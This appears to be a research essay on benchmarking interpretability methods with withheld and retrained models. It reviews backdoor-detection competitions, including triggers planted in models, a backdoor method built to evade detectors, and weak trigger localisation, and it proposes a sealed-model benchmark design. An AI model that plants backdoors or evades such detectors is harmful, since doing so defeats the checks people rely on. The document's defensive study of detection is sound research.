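They found no sign that detectors did much better on the test set than on the holdout set. This agrees with evidence from ImageNet that reusing a test set usually does less harm than the theory allows. But each set had only 288 models. A detector with 90% accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on each, so a real difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

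### When the models or backdoors changed

Detectors that did well on withheld models of a familiar kind did not necessarily work on other kinds. Reese and colleagues took three image rounds with different mixes of models and backdoors, and ran the detectors from each round on the models from all three. The best detectors from the second round did well on that round's models, but only slightly better than the other detectors on the third round's, and at least one of them did poorly on the fourth's. A team that did well in the third round had poor results on the models from the second and fourth.

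Some teams' detectors worked on a wider range of rounds as the programme went on, which the report counts as a success. But a team entering the fourth round already had the training models from the second and third. Only tests on later rounds, such as running a second-round detector on fourth-round models, show how well a detector works on a kind of model its developers hadn't seen.

In the fourth round, a model's architecture shifted detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. Reese and colleagues estimated this by fitting a decision tree to predict when each of 14 detectors was right or wrong, then calculating how much each property of the models contributed. They included only detectors that were already fairly accurate, and the training models probably covered the same architectures, so we can't infer from this how well detectors would work on a new architecture.

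Larger changes affected the scores, even when a team could refit its detector. One team calculated simple statistics of a model's weights, such as averages and extremes, and trained a classifier on them. The table gives the classifier's AUROC in seven later rounds.

| Type of model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 |
| Object detection | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 |
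| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 |

The method looks almost perfect on two of the malware rounds but mediocre on the third. Another team's gradient-based method scored 0.90 on an image round and 0.91 on a malware round, but 0.51 on object detection, hardly better than guessing.

The type of backdoor also mattered. While preparing a round on Android malware, the organisers tried several existing detectors to make sure the round would be difficult. The most successful had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on backdoors whose triggers were chosen in one particular way. In the image rounds, some triggers were small coloured shapes and others were colour filters over the whole picture. Many detectors searched for a compact patch that changes the model's answer, and a filter is not a compact patch.

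The way NIST made the models affected which detectors did well. Weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the weights, suited fine-tuned models because a detector could compare their weights with the original model's. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, worked better on models trained from scratch. A benchmark whose models were all made in one of these ways could therefore have favoured one family of methods, even with every test model withheld.

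Withholding models also doesn't fix flaws they share with the released ones. In an early language-model round, NIST fine-tuned the models on fixed trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would always complete the phrase, so the backdoor was very easy to find. NIST had to develop a different way of inserting triggers. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in model organisms could make a benchmark too easy in the same way.

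### Near-perfect detection and poor localisation

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022. The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, a third of them for the final test. Half of the 3,000 contained backdoors. The organisers released the test networks but withheld their labels. This is a weaker safeguard than TrojAI's, because a team can study the test networks and adapt its detector to them without the labels.

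In other tracks, participants knew the networks had backdoors and had to identify what the backdoors did. In one, they predicted which answer the trigger forces the network to give. In another, they marked the trigger's position and shape, and were scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions. This overlap was calculated the same way as Méloux and colleagues' overlap between circuits.

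| Task | Measure | Best entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a backdoor | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Predict the forced answer | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Detect evasive backdoors (final round) | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% |

For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with a backdoor method that another participant had designed to evade detectors. The three baseline detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%, compared with 62.9% to 73.7% in the earlier detection track, and two of them did no better than guessing. The two rounds also used different mixtures of networks, which may account for some of the fall. Participants still reached 100% by developing new detectors, so the baselines' low scores didn't mean that the new backdoors were hard to detect.

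Most winners used different approaches for different architectures and data sources. The team that won the detection track trained simple models on summary statistics of each layer's weights. Mazeika and colleagues report that this worked well on the three data sources that used convolutional networks. The fourth used vision transformers. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well on all four.

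### How far the case carries over

Backdoor detection is much easier to score than most explanations. Each model has a yes-or-no answer, whereas researchers seldom know the correct circuit or feature explanation. But the yes-or-no answer isn't always clear. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can produce weaknesses that resemble backdoors, for example when a classifier learns to associate cows with grass. A detector that flags such a model may have found a real problem, but this counts as a mistake in the score.

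A detector can also succeed without explaining anything, because statistics of the weights can reveal that a network has a backdoor without showing what the trigger is or how the network responds to it. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the best entry for locating triggers had an overlap of only 28.4%. This figure isn't directly comparable with an AUROC, and a network may contain unintended triggers as well as the planted one, although the organisers trained the networks in a way that should limit this. Still, the result shows that detection can be excellent on withheld models while the triggers remain mostly unidentified.

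The size of the gap between released and withheld models may not carry over to circuit methods either. TrojAI's detectors were often classifiers trained on hundreds of labelled models, so they could memorise peculiarities of those models. A circuit method with a threshold and a patching rule has far fewer settings to fit, but its developers may have tuned it on only one checkpoint. TrojAI's results don't show which difference matters more.

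The procedure itself is easier to apply to interpretability benchmarks. Organisers could run a submitted method on a hidden language model and measure the faithfulness of the circuit it returns. They wouldn't need to know the true circuit. This would test whether the method still finds faithful circuits on new weights, which MIB's private inputs can't do. It wouldn't show that the circuits are correct.

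Withheld models can also become public later. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) notes that anyone can now download the training, test and holdout models from TrojAI's rounds. The released models are still useful for comparing detectors, but a new detector's score on them could reflect tuning to those models.

### Withheld tests and tools built on other models

Two recent studies outside backdoor detection used related safeguards. In *Agentic-iModels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents design interpretable tools for predicting numbers from tables of data. An agent repeatedly changed the code, measured how well the tool predicted and how easily a language model could understand it, and used the results to choose the next change. To test understanding, the researchers showed the language model a written description of the fitted tool and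 asked questions such as what the tool would predict for a given input.

An agent that runs this loop dozens of times could easily find descriptions that only fit the test questions, so the researchers randomly split 200 tests into 43 for development and 157 for the final check. They also developed the tools on 65 datasets and held out another 16 to check whether the results generalised.

One evolved tool passed 71% of the 157 new tests, compared with 17% for TabPFN, the baseline that predicted best. On the 65 development datasets, the evolved tool predicted almost as well as TabPFN. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the tests, and chance could easily explain the gap between it and the evolved tool, but it predicted much less accurately. The evolved tool's advantage is therefore that it combines good predictions with a readable description. Singh and colleagues also report that the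 improvements carry over to the new datasets.

This study withholds tests and data but not models, because the loop creates the tools it explains and there is no existing network to withhold. The held-out tests come from the same six categories as the development tests, so they are better at detecting memorised answers than at showing whether the tools would remain understandable under a different kind of test.

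BestRand, a method for shortening benchmarks, comes closer to testing across models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate a model's score on a large set of questions from a small subset. BestRand draws many random subsets and runs a few "probe" models on a pool of the questions. It keeps the subset on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. The researchers then test other models on that subset and compare the results with those models' scores on the full benchmark.

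Over 44 text benchmarks and six subset sizes, BestRand's average error was 2.92 percentage points, compared with 3.47 for a randomly chosen subset. The researchers also tested BestRand on models from other families, models with a different range of scores, and models from a different period, and they report that it reduced the error by 21.8% on average. The subset was therefore useful for models beyond those used to choose it.

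Testing on more models doesn't remove every error. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that is too easy will raise most of their scores together. Ling and colleagues show that this shared error remains however many models they test on the same subset. Interpretability benchmarks that use the same sentences on every checkpoint have the same problem. BestRand estimates how well models answer questions and doesn't explain how they work, so its success on new models is a precedent for the test design but isn't evidence that interpretability methods will transfer.

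## Building a benchmark with held-out and retrained models

TrojAI's organisers showed that it is practical to run submitted software on models the submitters have never seen. No published interpretability benchmark seems to combine this with retrained variants. Such a benchmark could borrow most of its parts from existing work, though nobody has tested those parts together.

### Which models the score describes

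The organisers first have to decide which population of models a score should describe. This population could be narrow, such as models trained with the Pythia-160M recipe, or broad, such as English language models with fewer than a billion weights.

If eight of ten test models share a training recipe, a simple average of the models' scores mostly reflects that recipe. For a broader claim, the organisers should first average the scores within each recipe, then average across recipes.

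A method can only explain a behaviour that the model shows, so the definition should require, for example, that a model choose the right name in at least 90% of IOI sentences. The organisers should set this condition before they see any interpretability scores, and report how many models failed it. Outliers such as the two unusual 410M Pythia models would stay in the benchmark if they met the condition.

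### Public and sealed models

Suppose the task is IOI and the population is models trained with the Pythia-160M recipe. The original Pythia-160M, which already has a published circuit, could serve as a public anchor that every method runs on, so results would stay comparable with older work. The nine retrained PolyPythias models of the same size could form a development pool, on which developers can tune as much as they like. The sealed test pool would need new models, because anyone can download the existing ones.

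Training the sealed models takes the most compute. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) estimate that training each of their 25 BERT models would take about 1,728 hours on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. Ten such models would take 17,280 hours.

The organisers could reduce the compute needed for retraining to about a tenth by following the same training schedule but stopping at step 14,000 of 143,000. For development, they could use the public checkpoints from the same step, since van der Wal and colleagues published one every 1,000 steps. Several circuits emerge in Pythia models after 2 to 10 billion tokens, and 14,000 steps cover about 29 billion. However, the score would then apply to partly trained models, and the organisers would have to check that these models can do the task.

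The seeds of the sealed models also need to be secret, because anyone who knew a model's seed could use the public code and data to train a close copy of it. The organisers should draw these seeds at random from a large range instead of continuing the numbering of the public models.

If the population includes several recipes, the organisers should assign models of each recipe to the two pools at random. Otherwise the sealed pool might contain harder models than the development pool. The organisers could also keep one recipe out of the development pool to test how well methods work on an unfamiliar kind of model.

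### Why participants have to submit code

A list of heads or connections fits only one network, so participants need to submit a program instead. The program takes any model in the population and some inputs for finding the circuit, and returns an explanation in a standard format. The organisers would run it without internet access, as NIST did for TrojAI, and give every entry the same time and memory limits.

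The program may tune itself on each new model. It can keep connections with an effect above a fixed threshold, such as 0.01, or it can try ten thresholds and keep the one that works best on half of the supplied inputs. The second method may well do better on new weights. But the rules should prevent anyone from adjusting the program after seeing a sealed model.

Agents that rely on a commercial language model need a connection to it. The organisers could allow only that connection and record everything the agent sends.

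Storing the programs also lets the organisers rerun every old entry when they add new models, so older and newer methods are always compared on the same test.

### Scoring explanations by function

The score shouldn't depend on head numbers, since the same number can mean different things in different models. The problem extends beyond numbering because, as Srinivas points out in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, an invertible transformation can make a network's features unintelligible without changing what the network does. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) argues that explanations should therefore rest on quantities that stay the same across seeds and implementations.

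The organisers can score circuits by faithfulness because they can calculate it separately on each model, whichever heads the circuit contains. For planted behaviours, a judge can check whether the method identified the behaviour.

Another option is to test whether a method can predict a model's behavior. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. A model could fit the training data perfectly by checking either that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets are properly nested. The two rules give different answers on new strings such as ")(", and different models learned different rules. A method can examine a model on ordinary strings and predict which rule it will follow on the new ones. Because the right answer varies between models, a method can't succeed by always giving the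 same one.

Models can sometimes be compared directly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. A linear classifier that works on one model's final layer therefore has an equivalent on the other's, though single neurons may not match.

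*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) compares weights using a measure that ignores such arbitrary differences. The measure applies only to tensor-based models, a special class of networks, so a benchmark of ordinary language models can't rely on it yet.

### Variants from cheapest to most demanding

The variants differ in what they can reveal and in how much work they take.

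| Variant | What stays the same | What a lower score suggests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten weights | The function the model computes | The method depends on numbering or axes | No training |
| New data order | Starting weights and recipe | The method suits one order of the data | One training run |
| New training seed | Recipe | The method suits one set of weights | One training run |
| Changed recipe | Architecture and behaviour | The method suits models made in one way | A training run, plus work to match the behaviour |
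| New architecture | Behaviour | The method suits one architecture | A new or public model, plus changes to the software |

A training run can mean half an hour of fine-tuning or thousands of hours of training from scratch. The variants in the table also aren't strictly ordered by difficulty, since a new architecture may be easier to explain than the old one. An untuned baseline should therefore run on every variant as well.

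Changing only the data order is probably too weak a test for fine-tuned models, because it barely changed the CakeBake models' scores. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each interpretability method across several behaviours and many training methods, and not treating the result from any single model as meaningful. They suggest including students distilled from DPO-trained teachers, since these students take little compute to train and are hard to interpret. They also suggest matching the variants on how often they show the behaviour. They expect behaviours planted earlier in training to be harder to find. If so, a benchmark that changes only the last stage of training may still be too easy.

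### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position in a text separately, computes

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights, and φ is a simple function applied to each neuron. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list the changes that leave a transformer's output the same. If P is a matrix that only reorders the neurons, the new weights are

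W₁′ = P W₁, b₁′ = P b₁, W₂′ = W₂ Pᵀ

If the organisers reorder the neurons in a layer, neuron 347 might become neuron 12, but it keeps its incoming and outgoing connections. The organisers can also reorder the attention heads within a layer, because the model adds up their outputs.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that we can therefore multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the layer's output. The neuron's activation becomes ten times as large but has the same effect, so a method that ranks neurons by activation size would produce a different ranking. This rescaling doesn't work for GPT-2, whose neurons use the smoother GELU function.

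The organisers can also rotate the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that this leaves the output unchanged if the surrounding weights compensate. For a rotation matrix Q, the new weights are

W_embed′ = W_embed Q, W_in′ = Qᵀ W_in, W_out′ = W_out Q, W_head′ = Qᵀ W_head

Here W_embed turns tokens into vectors, W_in and W_out are the input and output weights of each attention or feed-forward block, and W_head produces the logits. Any output biases rotate too.

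The proof assumes that the network uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change that length. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction treats one direction differently from the rest, so an arbitrary rotation would change the output. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the subtraction and the learned scales into neighbouring weight matrices. The organisers would have to do this before rotating GPT-2 or Pythia.

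Inside a head, the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so a change to one matrix can cancel a change to the other. Fewer such changes cancel in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), the only changes that cancel in these models are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair of dimensions.

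A method that works with whole heads should find the same circuit in a rewritten model, apart from the numbering of the heads, and its score should change only by rounding error. A method that interprets single entries of the residual stream will probably fail after a rotation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) rotated the representations in image classifiers and counted how many units had a recognisable meaning. It concludes that theory justifies a focus on single neurons only in layers with certain activation functions.

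Rewritten models take almost no compute to make, but they can't detect most overfitting to a checkpoint. Patching a renumbered head has the same effect as before, so a threshold that happens to work on GPT-2 Small works equally well on every rewritten copy. Renumbering would mainly catch an agent that outputs memorized head numbers, and the layers in its answer would still be correct.

Theus and colleagues also used these changes to align independently trained GPT-2 models. After alignment, they could move in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's with little or no loss of performance. Some of the difference between seeds may therefore be only numbering and rotation, which would help methods transfer. But good performance along the line doesn't show that the two models use the same circuit for a particular task.

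### Randomised networks as controls

A benchmark should also include networks with nothing to find. Biderman and colleagues note that, like SAEs, saliency maps (which highlight the most important parts of an input) can give plausible results on networks with random starting weights.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They apply the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and calculate

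p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold. If researchers test 12 layers and divide the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests, they need at least 239 copies.

They tried the test on classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, using 20 random copies of the model each time. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. For the locations of places, they made copies of Pythia-160M with randomised attention and feed-forward blocks but kept the trained token embeddings. The trained model's final layers did better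 than the copies, so the model had learned something about location beyond what the embeddings contained.

Circuit methods need a different kind of control. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, shuffles parts of the attention weights and the feed-forward biases so that the network no longer performs the task. Shuffling keeps the individual weight values, so a method can't pass the test just by detecting weights of unusual size. If a method still finds a circuit that performs the task, it probably reports spurious components on ordinary models too.

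The usual faithfulness formula does not work for these networks because its denominator would be close to zero. The ACDC paper instead compares the patched network's output with the original trained model's. For planted behaviours, the equivalent control is a clean model, and the organisers should report how often each method wrongly detects a planted behaviour in it.

### How many inputs to use on each model

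With a limited budget, testing more inputs on each model means testing fewer models. Suppose a model costs c_m, including training it and running the methods on it, and scoring one input costs c_i. With K models and n inputs on each, the total cost is

B = K(c_m + n c_i)

Here B is the budget. Solving for K and substituting it into the variance from earlier, t²/K + v²/(Kn), gives

variance = (t² + v²/n)(c_m + n c_i) / B

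Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on n: t²c_i n, which grows as n increases, and v²c_m/n, which shrinks. The sum is smallest when they are equal:

n* = (v/t) × √(c_m/c_i)

If v = 0.5, t = 0.03 and each model takes 1,000 times as much compute as an input, n* is about 527. The table compares different choices under a compute budget equivalent to 30,000 inputs, again assuming the better method's true advantage is 0.01.

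| Inputs per model | Models | Standard deviation of the measured difference | Probability that the worse method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 0.0093 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.0084 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.0088 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.0101 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.0138 | 0.23 |
| 29,000 | 1 | 0.0301 | 0.37 |

Anything from 200 to 1,000 inputs works nearly as well as the optimum, but the organisers do need a rough value for t. If t were 0.003, n* would be about 5,270, and the benchmark would need fewer models. A pilot study on the development pool could estimate both t and v.

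The formula assumes that only the budget limits how many models the organisers can obtain. If only ten models exist, the organisers should use all ten and spend the rest of the budget on inputs.

### What to report

The organisers should publish every method's score on every checkpoint, using code names for the sealed ones. An average of 0.75 could mean that a method scores 0.75 everywhere, or that it scores 0.95 on most models and fails on a few.

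Confidence intervals have to account for the choice of models as well as inputs. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples both models and inputs with replacement, recalculates the average score, and repeats this many times, for example 1,000. The middle 95% of these averages can serve as a confidence interval. A comparison of two interpretability methods should use the same models and inputs for both in each repetition.

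Resampling only the models or only the test examples can make a difference look more reliable than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 models for each and test sentences about 60 occupations. The average difference in bias was 0.064. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the difference could have been due to chance.

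The proof for the Multi-Bootstrap covers only scores that are averages over inputs, although Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many others. Faithfulness is a ratio of averages, so the organisers should recalculate the whole ratio in each repetition. With only five models, the method underestimates the standard deviation due to models by about 11%. If several models share a recipe and the claim is about recipes in general, the organisers should resample whole recipes instead of single models.

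The same repetitions show how stable the ranking is. If method A beats method B in 950 of 1,000 repetitions, their order is fairly secure, but if it wins only 620, the leaderboard should show them as tied.

Overfitting should appear as a gap between the development and sealed scores. Since one pool may be harder than the other, the organisers should subtract the gap for an untuned baseline:

excess gap = (development − sealed, for the method) − (development − sealed, for the baseline)

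Suppose a method falls from 0.80 to 0.71 and the baseline from 0.70 to 0.66. The excess gap is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The organisers can calculate the gap between the anchor and the development pool in the same way to check whether a method was tuned too closely to the anchor.

Finally, the organisers can report how similar a method's explanations are across seeds. They first have to match the heads of each pair of models. Theus and colleagues do this by rotating one model to fit the other and pairing the heads with the most similar weights in each layer. A job can move between layers from one seed to another, so the search should include other layers too. Agreement is then

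κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of matched heads on which the two explanations agree (both include the head or both leave it out) and p_e is the share expected by chance. This is the same κ that van der Wal and colleagues used for the models' answers.

Suppose each model has 144 heads, each circuit contains 12, and the circuits share six after matching. The explanations agree on 132 heads, or 92%. But because both circuits leave out most heads, chance alone would give 85% agreement, so κ is only 0.45. The organisers should average κ over all pairs of models but keep it out of the ranking, because a method can produce consistent but wrong explanations.

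### Objections to the design

Almost no one can afford to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of weights. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of limited compute. They found that the stability of linguistic information followed similar patterns at all five sizes, so results from small models may carry over to larger ones. But this is little evidence about whether the ranking of interpretability methods would carry over. For large models, organisers can fine-tune variants from a shared base, as AuditBench did with a 70-billion-weight model, and limit their claims to that base. A company could also run stored programs on its own unreleased checkpoints and publish only the scores.

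Adding a model takes more compute if SAEs have to be trained on its activations. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs for Pythia-160M on 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the tokens used to train the model itself. For models that the organisers train in full, an SAE for one layer would therefore add only a few per cent to the compute. For downloaded models, it could be most of the compute. If SAEs make adding a model take ten times as much compute, the best number of inputs per model under the allocation formula rises by a factor of about three. The organisers could train the SAEs once and share them with every participant whose method needs them. To compare ways of training SAEs, they would have to run each participant's training code instead, preferably with at least two method seeds.

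The variants may also behave differently from one another. This is a limited problem for circuits, because faithfulness compares each circuit with its own model and every method is tested on the same models. It matters more if the behaviour is much weaker in some variants, where it may be harder to find. Matching the rate of the behaviour across variants helps, and the organisers should publish any rates that remain unequal.

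A sealed pool becomes a weaker test as participants learn from their scores, and the Ladder would help little with only ten models. The simplest protection is to allow very few submissions, perhaps two a year per team, and to publish how many each team has made. The organisers could also replace some of the sealed models each year, move the retired ones into the development pool, and rerun the stored programs on the new set.

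### A version for a small laboratory

A laboratory that can't train language models can still use the ten public Pythia-160M models. It could keep the original as the anchor, draw four of the others at random for development, and reserve the remaining five for testing once the method is final. These five aren't secret, so the laboratory should publish the split, the scoring rule and the baseline before it starts. It should also check beforehand that each model can do the task, without running any interpretability method on the test models.

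It would then run the finished method and an untuned baseline once on each of the five test models, with several method seeds if the method is random. Since the number of models is fixed, it should use as many inputs as is practical. Rewritten copies and randomised networks need no training. Each public training run already includes a checkpoint of the random starting weights, and generating more random weights takes seconds.

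Five test models are too few to distinguish closely matched methods. With the invented values of v and t, and 2,000 inputs on each model, the standard deviation of the measured difference would be 0.014, so a difference would have to be at least about 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise. The estimate of t would have a standard error of about a third of its value.

To get a larger sample, the laboratory could train its own small models on an artificial task, like the 270 bracket classifiers. It could withhold most of them and invite other groups to submit code. The results would describe only small models on one simple task, but the laboratory could test far more seeds than would be practical with full language models.
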